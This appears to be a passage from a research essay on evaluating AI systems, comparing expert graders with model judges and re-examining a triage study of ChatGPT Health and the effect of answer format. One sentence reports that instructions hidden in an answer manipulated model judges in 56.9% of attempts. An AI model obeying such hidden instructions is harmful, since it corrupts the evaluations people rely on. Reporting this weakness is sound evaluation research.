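| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 3.50 | 45.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 3.16 | 37.8% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 3.05 | 36.9% |

The models did worse on these 33 items than on the whole set, so the right comparison for the experts' 92.4% is Fable 5's 39.4% on the same items, not its 56.9% on the whole set. All six models now have newer successors.

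The gap is very large, but the comparison favours the experts because they wrote both the checklists and the answers, so they knew which points would earn credit. The effect is visible in the table, where the experts led Fable 5 by 40 percentage points on the checklist but by only 0.29 points out of 5 on the rubric, which nobody had tailored to a particular answer. A fairer comparison would use an equally qualified expert who had seen the question but not the checklist.

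Graders also ranked the expert's answer above all six models' replies in 74% of cases. This is better evidence that the experts' answers were superior, because a grader can prefer a reply for any reason. But the same graders had to fill in the checklist, which may have influenced their preferences.

The pass mark also has a weakness. Because the rubric score is an average of five qualities, good presentation can make up for bad reasoning. For example, one grader gave the memo that recommended the German plan for the grocery chain only 2 for reasoning, but 5 each for its facts, its plan and its clarity, and 4 for suiting the market. Its average was 4.2, far above the pass mark, and it failed only because it met so little of the checklist. The other grader gave it 1 for reasoning and an average of 1.8.

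### How far EuroExec's graders agreed

Those two graders were unusually far apart on the rubric, but disagreement was common. Arnal and colleagues measured how well graders' rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which compares the order of each pair of replies. Six replies make 15 pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that both graders put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by 15. If they agree on ten pairs and disagree on five, tau is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and exactly reversed ones −1.

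EuroExec's graders agreed most when their rankings were calculated from the checklist, which had the most specific questions. Tau between graders was 0.43 for those rankings, 0.35 for rankings calculated from their rubric scores and 0.34 for the rankings they gave directly. Ignoring ties, two experts reading the same replies ordered roughly three in ten pairs differently.

This much disagreement makes the grade for a single reply unreliable, but it affects an average over hundreds of replies less. A random sample of about 100 items was typically enough to separate each model's rubric score from the next at the 1% significance level. The ten strictest and the ten most lenient graders also produced nearly the same order of models. Nagl describes a similar effect among 17 American law professors who graded the same essays. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single professor's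 grades was 0.58, and that of the panel's average was 0.96.

EuroExec's pass rates don't show how often its two graders disagreed. Each grader's verdict evidently counts separately, because a result of 92.4% matches 61 of 66 gradings but no whole number of the 33 items. A pass rate of 50% could therefore mean that both graders passed the same half of the replies, or that they disagreed about every one.

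All five authors work at the company Sovrano AI, and the project paid its graders monthly stipends based on early-career salaries. The authors concluded that no automatic method matches expert grading, and they had a reason to do so because they had invested so much in it. Their own figures are consistent with a more favourable view of model judges.

### A model judge on the same replies

Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek v4-Pro complete the same checklist, rubric and ranking tasks as the experts. Its rankings matched an individual expert's more closely than two experts' rankings matched each other.

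| Kendall's tau for rankings based on | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

However, the judge exaggerated the differences between models. It gave Fable 5 an average rubric score of 4.54, compared with 4.14 from the experts, and gave Mistral Large 2.72, compared with 3.04. It scored the top three models higher than the experts did and the bottom three lower. On the checklist, it scored every model lower than the experts did, by less than one percentage point for Fable 5 and by more than ten for Mistral Large.

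Arnal and colleagues conclude that the close agreement is an artefact of these exaggerated scores, and that the judge fails to capture the subtlety and variety of expert opinion. The first conclusion can't be quite right, because tau depends only on the order of the replies, and stretching the scores without changing that order doesn't affect it.

A calculation suggests another explanation. Assume that most experts would prefer one reply in every pair, and that each expert independently picks it 80% of the time. Two experts then agree on 68% of pairs, because both pick it in 64% and both miss it in 4%. That gives a tau of 0.36. A judge that picks the preferred reply 90% of the time agrees with each expert on 74% of pairs, for a tau of 0.48. These values are very close to those for direct preference and the rubric. The judge's results are therefore what one would expect from a grader more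 consistent than a single expert.

The judge may have been consistent because it read each reply more evenly than a tired human would, or because it recognised and rewarded the polished style of a strong model. Fable 5 usually writes better replies than Mistral Large, so a judge that rewarded style would still agree with the experts most of the time, but it would miss the cases in which the stronger model gives bad advice.

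*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found earlier evidence of this kind of bias. Judges compared pairs of answers to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and favoured the answer from the stronger model. The suggested reason is that better models write more convincingly. Checking whether the same happened in EuroExec would require looking at the items on which experts preferred a model that usually does worse, and seeing whether the judge agreed with the experts.

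A judge that exaggerates may still be good enough for some purposes. DeepSeek ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, on both the rubric and the checklist. A company that only wanted to choose one of the six would have made the same choice without paying for 4,000 hours of grading.

That argument is strongest when the systems differ a lot, as these six do. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search systems, points out that adding systems of widely varying quality can raise the correlation between a judge's ranking and a human one. The judge may still be unable to distinguish the best few, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between.

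A correct ranking also doesn't establish that any system is good enough to use. Nagl observes that a judge could correlate perfectly with human graders while giving every answer three points too many. That wouldn't change the ranking, but it could change who passes. In EuroExec, the experts found that GPT-5.5 met 58.4% of the checklist on average, just under the 60% that a reply needs to pass, while the judge's figure was 51.1%. With the same pass mark, the judge would probably have failed many replies that the experts passed.

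### Judges in fields that need expertise

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about model judges. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of replies to 25 questions from their own field. GPT-4o wrote one reply in each pair and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the other. GPT-4 was the model judge.

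| Agreement on the better reply | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the judge did only 10 to 14 points better than chance, while the experts did 22 to 25 points better. Telling the judge to act as an expert added four points.

The written reasons explain some of the difference. One psychologist called a reply harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often failed to mention such dangers. It also tended to treat more detailed replies as clearer, whereas the experts often preferred a short reply that would not overwhelm a client.

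All three models are long out of date, and at least one of these faults has become less common. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined 15 judges and found a strong bias towards long answers in the cheap ones but none in the most advanced. Evaluators therefore need to test the judge they intend to use.

Newer model judges often do well when they have a checklist. In *LexRubric* (June 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, the model Qwen3.6-27B and human experts gave the same mark on 79% of checklist points. Their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.59, the same as between two experts on PRBench's checklists for law and finance. But the two benchmarks use different tasks, and Nagl lists no figure for agreement among LexRubric's own experts, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from the judge's errors.

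Even when both figures exist, comparing them can be misleading. Nagl cites a benchmark of American legal research in which model judges had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority verdict of three attorneys, while individual attorneys had a kappa of 0.64 with each other. A majority verdict varies less than one person's and is easier to agree with, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the model judges are better than an attorney.

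*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, gives the same warning about its own results. Its two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.40 on the quality that was hardest to judge, yet two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average. A fair test would compare both the judge and one held-out expert with the rest of the panel.

### What the judge needs to know

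A November 2026 study by Heerschap and colleagues shows how much a judge can gain from an expert's answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both preferred the same triage tool as the clinicians, but GPT-5.2's scores on individual cases were only weakly related to the clinicians', with an average correlation of about 0.19. Even that figure overstates the agreement, because the researchers ignored minus signs when averaging, so a judge that reversed the clinicians' order on some quality would have raised the average. However, the clinicians gave the better tool nearly full marks, which left little variation for any judge to match.

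Clinicians had also written reference answers for the tool with fixed questions. When GPT-5.2 was given these answers, its correlation with the clinicians on whether the triage advice was appropriate rose from 0.31 to 0.73, while its correlation on qualities such as brevity and fluency hardly changed. The model was apparently much better at comparing a recommendation with the right one than at working out the right one itself. This is encouraging for a task-based suite, since every scenario comes with an expected outcome.

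Nagl reaches a similar conclusion about law. Without guidance for the particular task, model judges' scores sometimes had almost no correlation with human graders' scores, and a checklist written for the task improved agreement more than anything else. Such guidance doesn't always help, however. In a study of German law exams, adding a marking scheme and a sample solution brought GPT-5's grades closer to the human graders' but moved GPT-5.1's further away.

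A model judge with the right answer can also overlook an error that an expert would consider fatal. Nagl describes a Polish study in which models wrote three judgments for a professional exam on public procurement. The examination committee failed all three for grave errors, giving them between 8 and 37 points out of 100. A model judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them between 85 and 90. The study didn't test whether a compulsory point for each grave error would have prevented this.

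Model judges are also poor at identifying legitimate disagreement among experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 model judges graded 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. The examiners mostly agreed where the grading rules were explicit, but where the rules were silent, one often disagreed with the other two. Nagl reports that in those cases 22 of the 26 model judges scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible. More capable models were, if anything, further from that reading. An evaluator who wants to report disputed scenarios separately therefore can't rely on model judges to find them.

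In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a majority vote of five judges was no better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to disagree with people about the same replies. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the marking criteria made judges agree more with each other but not with people. Close agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

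Instructions hidden in an answer can also manipulate the model grading it, though a human grader would find them odd. Nagl cites a test in which such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

### What experts notice, and what they miss

A checklist limits experts as well as models, because it directs them to what its author thought of. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lawyers judge better without one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote replies to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, labeled excellent, good and intermediate. Then 51 lawyers either scored replies with a checklist written for the task or chose the better of two replies.

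When the lawyers compared pairs of replies, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. The checklist scores put the higher level first only 54.2% of the time, hardly better than chance. On about three quarters of the individual checklist points, replies of different quality got the same mark. Comparing a pair took a median of 1.9 minutes, while completing a checklist took 4.7 minutes.

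Experienced lawyers may have recognised depth and persuasive force that the checklist left out. Or they may have favoured longer replies, since the better replies were usually longer. Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing which reply in a pair was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If all of that were bias, the lawyers' score would fall from 66.9% to roughly 56%, close to the checklist's result. But a good legal reply may need to be long to cover the exceptions, so some of the preference for length was probably justified.

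Comparing pairs also has a limitation for a task-based suite, because it shows only which of two replies is better, and both may tell the claimant to file too late.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what experts notice. Ten scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, put questions about their own papers to a system based on Mixtral-8x7B, a small, now old model. They first commented freely on the answers, then went through a list of questions about specific kinds of error.

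In their free comments, all ten experts noted places where the system had misunderstood a paper, and eight found answers that missed the main point. One expert had asked how diffractive optics, which bend light with tiny surface patterns, are made, but the system described their properties and uses. The expert said, "None of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked." A grader who checked only the facts would have given that answer a high mark.

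The same experts overlooked errors that were easy to verify. Only one of the ten deliberately checked the citations. Others noticed citation errors by chance, including one expert who found an error in their own name. When a checklist question prompted them to look for invented details in citations, eight found some. Experts therefore find different errors when they comment freely than when they follow fixed criteria, and graders should probably write down their impressions before they open the checklist. Going through all 34 questions was tiring, however, so a longer checklist isn't always better.

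Fatigue can take experts out of the process altogether. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher worked for 12 weeks in 2025 alongside a university team that was building a chatbot to advise teachers. The developers drafted criteria for a model judge, but these were too generic, so they asked teaching experts to improve them in workshops. The experts compared the judge's scores with their own opinions, found mismatches, and made the criteria more descriptive. Most of their edits were small because they couldn't see during the session whether a new wording changed the judge's scores.

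The team then asked the experts to grade the chatbot's conversations, but this proved too tedious. The developers took over the grading, reasoning that they had learned from the workshops how the experts would judge. An evaluation can therefore use experts' criteria even though no expert reads most of the replies.

The developers also looked for criteria that separated one model from another, and suspected that a criterion was unimportant if most scores on it were perfect. That makes sense for ranking models, but it would be a mistake in a safety test, where every system should get a perfect score on a criterion such as "doesn't give a false deadline".

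### Sharing the work

Arnal and colleagues expect it to become harder to add new models to EuroExec as they lose access to the original expert graders. If other graders marked a later model, its marks would not be strictly comparable. A model judge can mark a new model the day it comes out, but the judge can also become unavailable. Heerschap and colleagues had to switch models for part of their study because GPT-4o was no longer available.

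Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest dividing the work by type of error. Software could check whether a cited source exists or whether the symbols in an equation match the original, while experts would look for missed main points and misunderstood questions. *Xpertbench* (2026) instead shows the model judge examples of experts' marking before it grades.

Evaluators can also correct for a judge's mistakes instead of treating its marks as the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of how well a system did. In the simplest version, experts grade a sample of replies that the judge has also graded. Say the judge passes 90% of the replies that the experts pass and 20% of those they fail. If it passes 55% of a system's replies overall, the share the experts would have passed is

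(0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50

The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose a more fluent system's replies deserve to pass equally often, but the judge wrongly passes 40% of its bad ones. The judge would pass 65% of the system's replies overall, and the formula above would turn that into 64% instead of 50%. Experts therefore need to grade a sample from every system, including new ones.

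How much expert time this saves depends on how accurate the judge is. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a proof that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it grades, correcting its bias can at most halve the number of expert grades needed. For a project the size of EuroExec, that would still leave about 2,000 hours of expert work.

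## How the required answer format changes the result: a dispute over emergency triage

When a test requires a system to answer with a single letter, software can check the answers, so the evaluator doesn't need expert graders or model judges. But the system then can't ask a question or attach a condition to its advice. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much this restriction explained an alarming result for a health chatbot.

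### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, ran the first independent safety test of the chatbot from 9 to 11 January, when, according to their log, it used a version of GPT-5 mini. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

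The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. The triage scale had four levels: A (stay at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) and D (go to the emergency department now).

Three physicians independently chose the right triage level for each of the 60 vignettes, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. They settled on a single level for 30 vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other 30. They agreed very closely (kappa 0.90). However, all three co-wrote the study and used guidelines that one of them had compiled, so they were less independent than three outside doctors would have been.

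Each vignette had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. That made 960 prompts, each in a new conversation. The chatbot had to give an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter and a confidence percentage. It had to use only the information in the message and choose a level even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

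On the vignettes with a single accepted level, ChatGPT Health chose that level in 66% of replies. It was most accurate in the middle of the scale, with 93% correct at level B and 77% at level C. But it over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 64.8% of replies, and under-triaged emergencies in 51.6% (33 of 64). The second figure made the news, and a typical headline was Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

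### Four vignettes and two diagnoses

The 64 emergency replies came from only two scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the other, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes has diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes acids build up in the blood.

| Vignette | Replies below emergency level |
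|---|---|
| Asthma, with objective data | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| DKA, with objective data | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (eight vignettes, added later) | 0 of 128 |

Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The team added the textbook cases in the last row after a peer reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, and ChatGPT Health sent all of those patients to the emergency department. Ramaswamy told Mount Sinai that the chatbot struggled in "more nuanced situations where the danger is not immediately obvious". That may be true, but two diagnoses are too few to establish a pattern, and the chatbot mostly got one of them right. If all six diagnoses count, it missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 51.6% is an estimate of how often it fails in real emergencies, because the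 team didn't choose the diagnoses to match what users ask about.

The headline rate also depends on which answers the physicians accepted. For 24 vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding from the upper digestive tract, they accepted either C or D, and ChatGPT Health stayed within that range in 99.5% of replies. Advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours therefore counted as correct for suspected appendicitis but as a missed emergency for asthma. If the physicians had also accepted both levels for asthma, DKA would have been the only clear emergency left, and the headline rate would have been 5 of 32, or 16%.

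The over-triage figure also comes from few cases, with four complaints in two versions each. For one complaint, rectal bleeding in a young adult, probably from haemorrhoids, 31 of the 32 replies recommended more care than the physicians did. The chatbot over-triaged 95% of the home cases when it had no objective data and 34% when it did.

### How much information 64 replies contain

As with the 11 versions of each NOHARM case, 16 replies to one vignette provide less information than replies to 16 different vignettes would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

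design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of replies per vignette, and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same vignette, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With 16 replies per vignette and an assumed correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.6 = 10. The 64 replies therefore contain about as much information as one reply to each of six unrelated vignettes (64 / 10 = 6.4).

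The assumed correlation is realistic. A standard estimate from the four counts in the table gives 0.62, although four vignettes are too few to estimate it well.

If the 64 replies were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the under-triage rate would run from about 40% to 63%. With an effective sample of 6.4, it runs from about 20% to 82%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the four vignettes as unrelated when they describe the same two patients, each twice.

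In their response to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues recognised that replies to the same vignette aren't independent, and they allowed for this when they examined the chatbot's stated confidence. Confidence was on average 3.2 percentage points higher for correct replies than for wrong ones, but the association was no longer significant once the team accounted for differences between vignettes. Apparently, the chatbot's stated confidence was higher on easier cases but didn't help distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same case.

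One reviewer made the related objection that if changing the patient's race or gender hardly affects the reply, the team hadn't really tested the chatbot 960 times.

### The same vignettes in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude models. Newer versions have since been released. The team used only the reference variant of each vignette, in which nobody plays down the symptoms and nothing makes care hard to get.

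Each model received every vignette in four formats. The first was the original prompt. The second was the same prompt without the answer instructions, so the model replied in prose. The third was the vignette rewritten as a patient's message, with all the medical facts but no instructions. The message about DKA ends, "Do I need to be seen right away, or can this wait?" The fourth was the patient's message followed by an instruction to reply with only one letter. A physician checked the rewritten messages, and the researchers replaced eight of them. Two models acting as judges converted the prose replies into letters.

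| Format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer in prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message, answer in prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the first format and the third. The 50.0% is close to ChatGPT Health's 51.6% only by coincidence, since ChatGPT Health had answered with letters.

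The errors also fell on different patients. With the original prompt, the six models failed to send patients to the emergency department only in the asthma vignette without objective data. When the models answered patients' messages in prose, the judges found misses in all four vignettes except the one describing DKA with laboratory results.

### What the prose replies recommended

Every emergency that the judges marked as under-triaged got a C. For the diabetic patient without laboratory results, the usual advice was that this looked like DKA and that the patient should check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, get medical care the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges had been told to score the main recommendation and disregard the conditions, so they gave this advice a C.

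But C means care within 24 to 48 hours, and the advice was to get care "today". The scale has no level between waiting up to two days and going to the emergency department immediately, so a judge has to rate same-day advice as either more or less urgent than it is. A diabetic patient who owns a meter and follows this advice could be on the way to hospital within minutes.

Conditional replies like this were common. By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 prose replies to patients' messages made more urgent care depend on something the model didn't know. On the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 replies did so. More than a third of all the replies asked the patient at least one question, although the original prompt had discouraged questions and nobody in this test would answer them.

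The judges' disagreements show how much the result depends on how prose replies are assigned to triage categories. When the DKA vignette without laboratory results kept its original wording but allowed prose, each of the six models replied once. One judge counted one reply as sending the patient to the emergency department, and the other counted five. The under-triage rate on that vignette was therefore 83% by the first judge's count and 17% by the second's.

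### When a clinician rejects the expected outcome

The replication team also had a physician review a sample of replies weighted towards difficult cases. The physician rated the advice as safe in 20 of 23 replies. On 15 contested cases, the physician chose a triage level within the original study's accepted range only six times. For example, the physician didn't accept that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler.

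This is one doctor's opinion against that of three, who could cite asthma guidelines, and the sample was small. The objection is stronger for the version of the vignette that gives only symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues justify the emergency level by the patient's raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and weak peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out), which together suggest that the lungs are about to fail. The symptoms-only version leaves out all three measurements but keeps the same expected outcome. Of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses, 15 came from that version.

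The diabetes vignette has a similar problem. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that someone who knows they have type 1 diabetes would normally have a blood sugar reading to hand. A vignette without one describes a patient doctors would seldom meet, unless the patient was only just developing diabetes, which would be a different case.

### What the replication leaves open

Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so they can't show how it would have answered in prose. They also can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring, because the models wrote a new reply for each format. A model may give different advice when it must choose a letter than when it can explain its answer and attach conditions. The letter-only format allowed no explanation, whereas the original prompt included a request for one. To isolate the effect of scoring, researchers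 could ask several doctors to assign a triage level to each existing prose reply.

The replication's emergency rates, like the headline result they challenge, rest on few independent replies. Six models answered each of the four vignettes twice in every format except the second, which had only one run. Two runs gave 48 replies per format, which are worth about six independent ones under the same assumed correlation of 0.6. The comparison between formats is more reliable than the rates because every format used the same vignettes, but other diagnoses might give a different result.

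The team's earlier experiment used 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recommended emergency care in 0 to 6 of 25 attempts when they had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when they could write prose. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The first version of the paper, published in March, concluded that the answer format, not the models' ability, caused triage failures. After the larger experiment pointed the other way, the team changed the title and withdrew the general claim that natural conversation corrects triage failures.

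The format effect differs between models as well as between cases. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on the 60 patient messages. Answering in prose raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 17 percentage points and lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B by 10 points. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 7 points, though that drop could have been due to chance.

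The researchers then examined the models' internal activity. They could tell almost perfectly whether a case was an emergency from a model's activity while it processed the patient's story, and equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker just before the model produced its letter. This suggests that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer, at least in small models. For Gemma 3 4B, changing only which letter stood for which advice raised accuracy to the level it reached in prose.

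### The case for the original study

Ramaswamy and colleagues had already responded to several of these criticisms during peer review. Reviewers told them that real patients write longer and less orderly messages, and that an open-ended reply might contain hedged advice that a single letter would hide. The researchers replied that they needed standardised wording to isolate the effects of race, gender, access to care and a relative's reassurance. They defended the single-letter answer by saying that it maps reproducibly onto the expected outcome and leaves less room for interpretation afterwards. They also added the forced choice to the paper's limitations.

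The replication supports their argument for requiring a letter answer. Its two judges disagreed about 11.5% of the replies they scored, and a letter can be scored without a judge. An evaluator who switches to prose therefore removes the distortion caused by the letter format but introduces another through judging.

The paper's claim that 51.6% is probably a lower bound is weaker. It assumes that the chatbot would do no better with the incomplete information that real patients provide. But in the paper's test, the chatbot under-triaged 56% of emergencies with objective data and 47% without. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that less information means more missed emergencies. The argument works better for patients who can stay at home, since removing the data greatly increased over-triage.

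The chatbot's explanations, which weren't limited to one letter, are the best evidence of a real fault. In some replies about DKA, it named the condition correctly but advised the patient to get a medical assessment "soon". For the asthma patient, it identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early warning but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. A patient who read only these explanations would not know to go to hospital immediately.

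Format also can't explain why the other models did better with the same prompt. They sent the asthma patient with objective data to the emergency department in 12 of 12 replies, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. Part of the difference could come from the variants, because all 12 replies were to the reference variant. ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergency vignettes in their reference variants. But with so few replies, and given its failure rates across all 16 variants, it would have missed one or none by chance about one time in six.

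Testing only the reference variant can also hide a serious weakness. In a side experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original prompt to give Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of each of the two symptoms-only emergencies. It sent the DKA patient to the emergency department in all 8 replies when nobody had played down the symptoms, but in 1 of 8 when somebody had. Across both emergencies, it missed 16 of 32, while GPT-5.2 missed none. The original study's variants therefore tested something important, even though a relative's reassurance had no clear effect on ChatGPT Health's replies to the clear cases.

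### A tool for doctors on the same vignettes

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication. Medical Economics reported in March that OpenAI had objected that it designed ChatGPT Health for conversations of several turns, not for a single prompt with a single triage answer.

Two of the original authors, Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang, helped run the same benchmark on OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions from medical sources. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that the tool under-triaged emergencies in 8 of 64 replies (12.5%), all of them to symptoms-only vignettes. It over-triaged 68.0% of the patients who could stay at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health did.

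The two products missed emergencies at very different rates on a benchmark with the same vignettes and variants, so the result doesn't depend on format alone. But both rates come from the same two diagnoses, and the difference could be smaller or larger for other diagnoses.

OpenEvidence also declined to give a triage level in 65 of the 960 replies. All 65 were to patients without objective data who could stay at home or wait for a routine appointment. Jia and colleagues counted these refusals separately. On the vignettes with one accepted level, 449 of 480 replies gave a recommendation, and 71.3% of those were correct. If the 31 refusals count as failures, the figure falls to 66.7%, close to ChatGPT Health's 66.2%. Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the case. Refusing to advise someone with a sore throat is unlikely to harm them, but it doesn't help them decide whether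 to see a doctor.

### A finer scale and a rule for conditions

Evaluators can score prose more easily with a better scale. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026 on 150 patients' questions about respiratory health. Their five-level scale separates same-day care from care within 24 to 72 hours.

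They also set a rule for conditional advice before testing. The two respiratory physicians who graded the replies used the level that a reply linked to the symptoms in the question, and ignored any advice that depended on symptoms or findings the patient hadn't mentioned. Of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These rates come from 50 different questions, so they are much more informative than 64 replies to four vignettes. But they can't be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's rate, because the questions, scale and models all differ.

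Under this rule, the usual prose reply to the diabetic patient would count as same-day care, because the patient hadn't given readings. If the expected outcome were the emergency department, the reply would still fail by one level. A rule can make graders consistent, but it doesn't show what the system would have advised with the readings.

### Conversations with scripted answers

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose that evaluators let the system ask its questions, reply with answers written in advance, and then score its advice. They consider this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work. Because the patient's answers are fixed, every system gets the same facts, and the evaluator doesn't need a simulated user, which might vary its phrasing or invent a symptom.

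For the diabetic patient, much of the script already exists in the version with laboratory results. A system that asks about blood sugar would learn that it is 320 mg/dL, more than three times the upper limit of normal, and one that asks about ketones would learn that they are high. The right advice would probably follow, because when the six models had these results from the start, they sent the patient to the emergency department in all 42 replies across the four formats.

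The asthma patient would be a harder test. Even when the patient's message included the objective data, the judges found that only 7 or 8 of the 12 prose replies recommended emergency care. A scripted conversation might therefore remove most of the apparent failures on DKA but leave many of the asthma failures. It also wouldn't settle whether the emergency department is the only right answer for the asthma patient.

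The script has to handle unexpected questions, perhaps with a standard reply such as "I don't know". It also needs a second version in which the diabetic patient has no meter. The right advice then is to go to hospital without a reading, and a system that keeps asking for one wastes time in an emergency.

Evaluators should score the first reply as well as the last, because real users can leave at any point. Suppose one system replies only "What is your blood sugar?" and another tells the patient to check their blood sugar now and go to the emergency department if it is high or they can't measure it. Both systems may give the same correct advice by the end of the script, but a patient who closes the app after the first message gets usable advice only from the second.

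## Expert review of real questions in government answer services

A test suite contains only the situations its authors thought of, just as the script for the diabetic patient covers only the questions its author expected. An organisation that already runs an answer service can collect different evidence by having experts review the questions people actually asked.

A fixed suite is better than live questions for repeated comparison. If this year's version of a system does better than last year's on the same scenarios with the same expected outcomes, and the gap is too large to be chance, the system has improved at those scenarios. Live questions change from week to week, but they cover topics the suite's writers did not foresee. In the second public trial of AI Answers, the Canadian service from the pension example, more than a tenth of the questions were about the service itself. Another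 90 answers dealt with the border agency's revenue system, although the invitation to try the service appeared only on general pages such as "Sign in" and "Change address". The federal budget also came out during that trial, prompting questions that nobody could have written into a suite the month before. The team added instructions about the budget within the hour and reports that every question about the announcement got a clear, accurate answer.

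A live question also lacks much of what a scenario contains. The reviewer sees what the user typed, but not the letter in front of them, the options they were weighing or what they did afterwards. The reviewer can usually judge whether a reply is correct and useful for the question as asked, but often can't tell whether it was right for the person who asked.

### Three trials in Canada

The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025, later updated) describes three trials of AI Answers between June 2025 and January 2026. Visitors to government websites asked 7,851 questions, and reviewers, mostly experts from the departments concerned, checked about 30% of the answers. This sample is far larger than the six questions the Auditor General's staff asked the tax agency's chatbot.

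| Trial | Questions | Pages with the invitation | Accurate | Golden | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to July 2025 | 1,763 | 2 | 94% | 66% | 88% |
| October to November 2025 | 2,866 | 12 | 95% | 80.5% | 77% |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 3,222 | 112 | 96.7% | | 65% |

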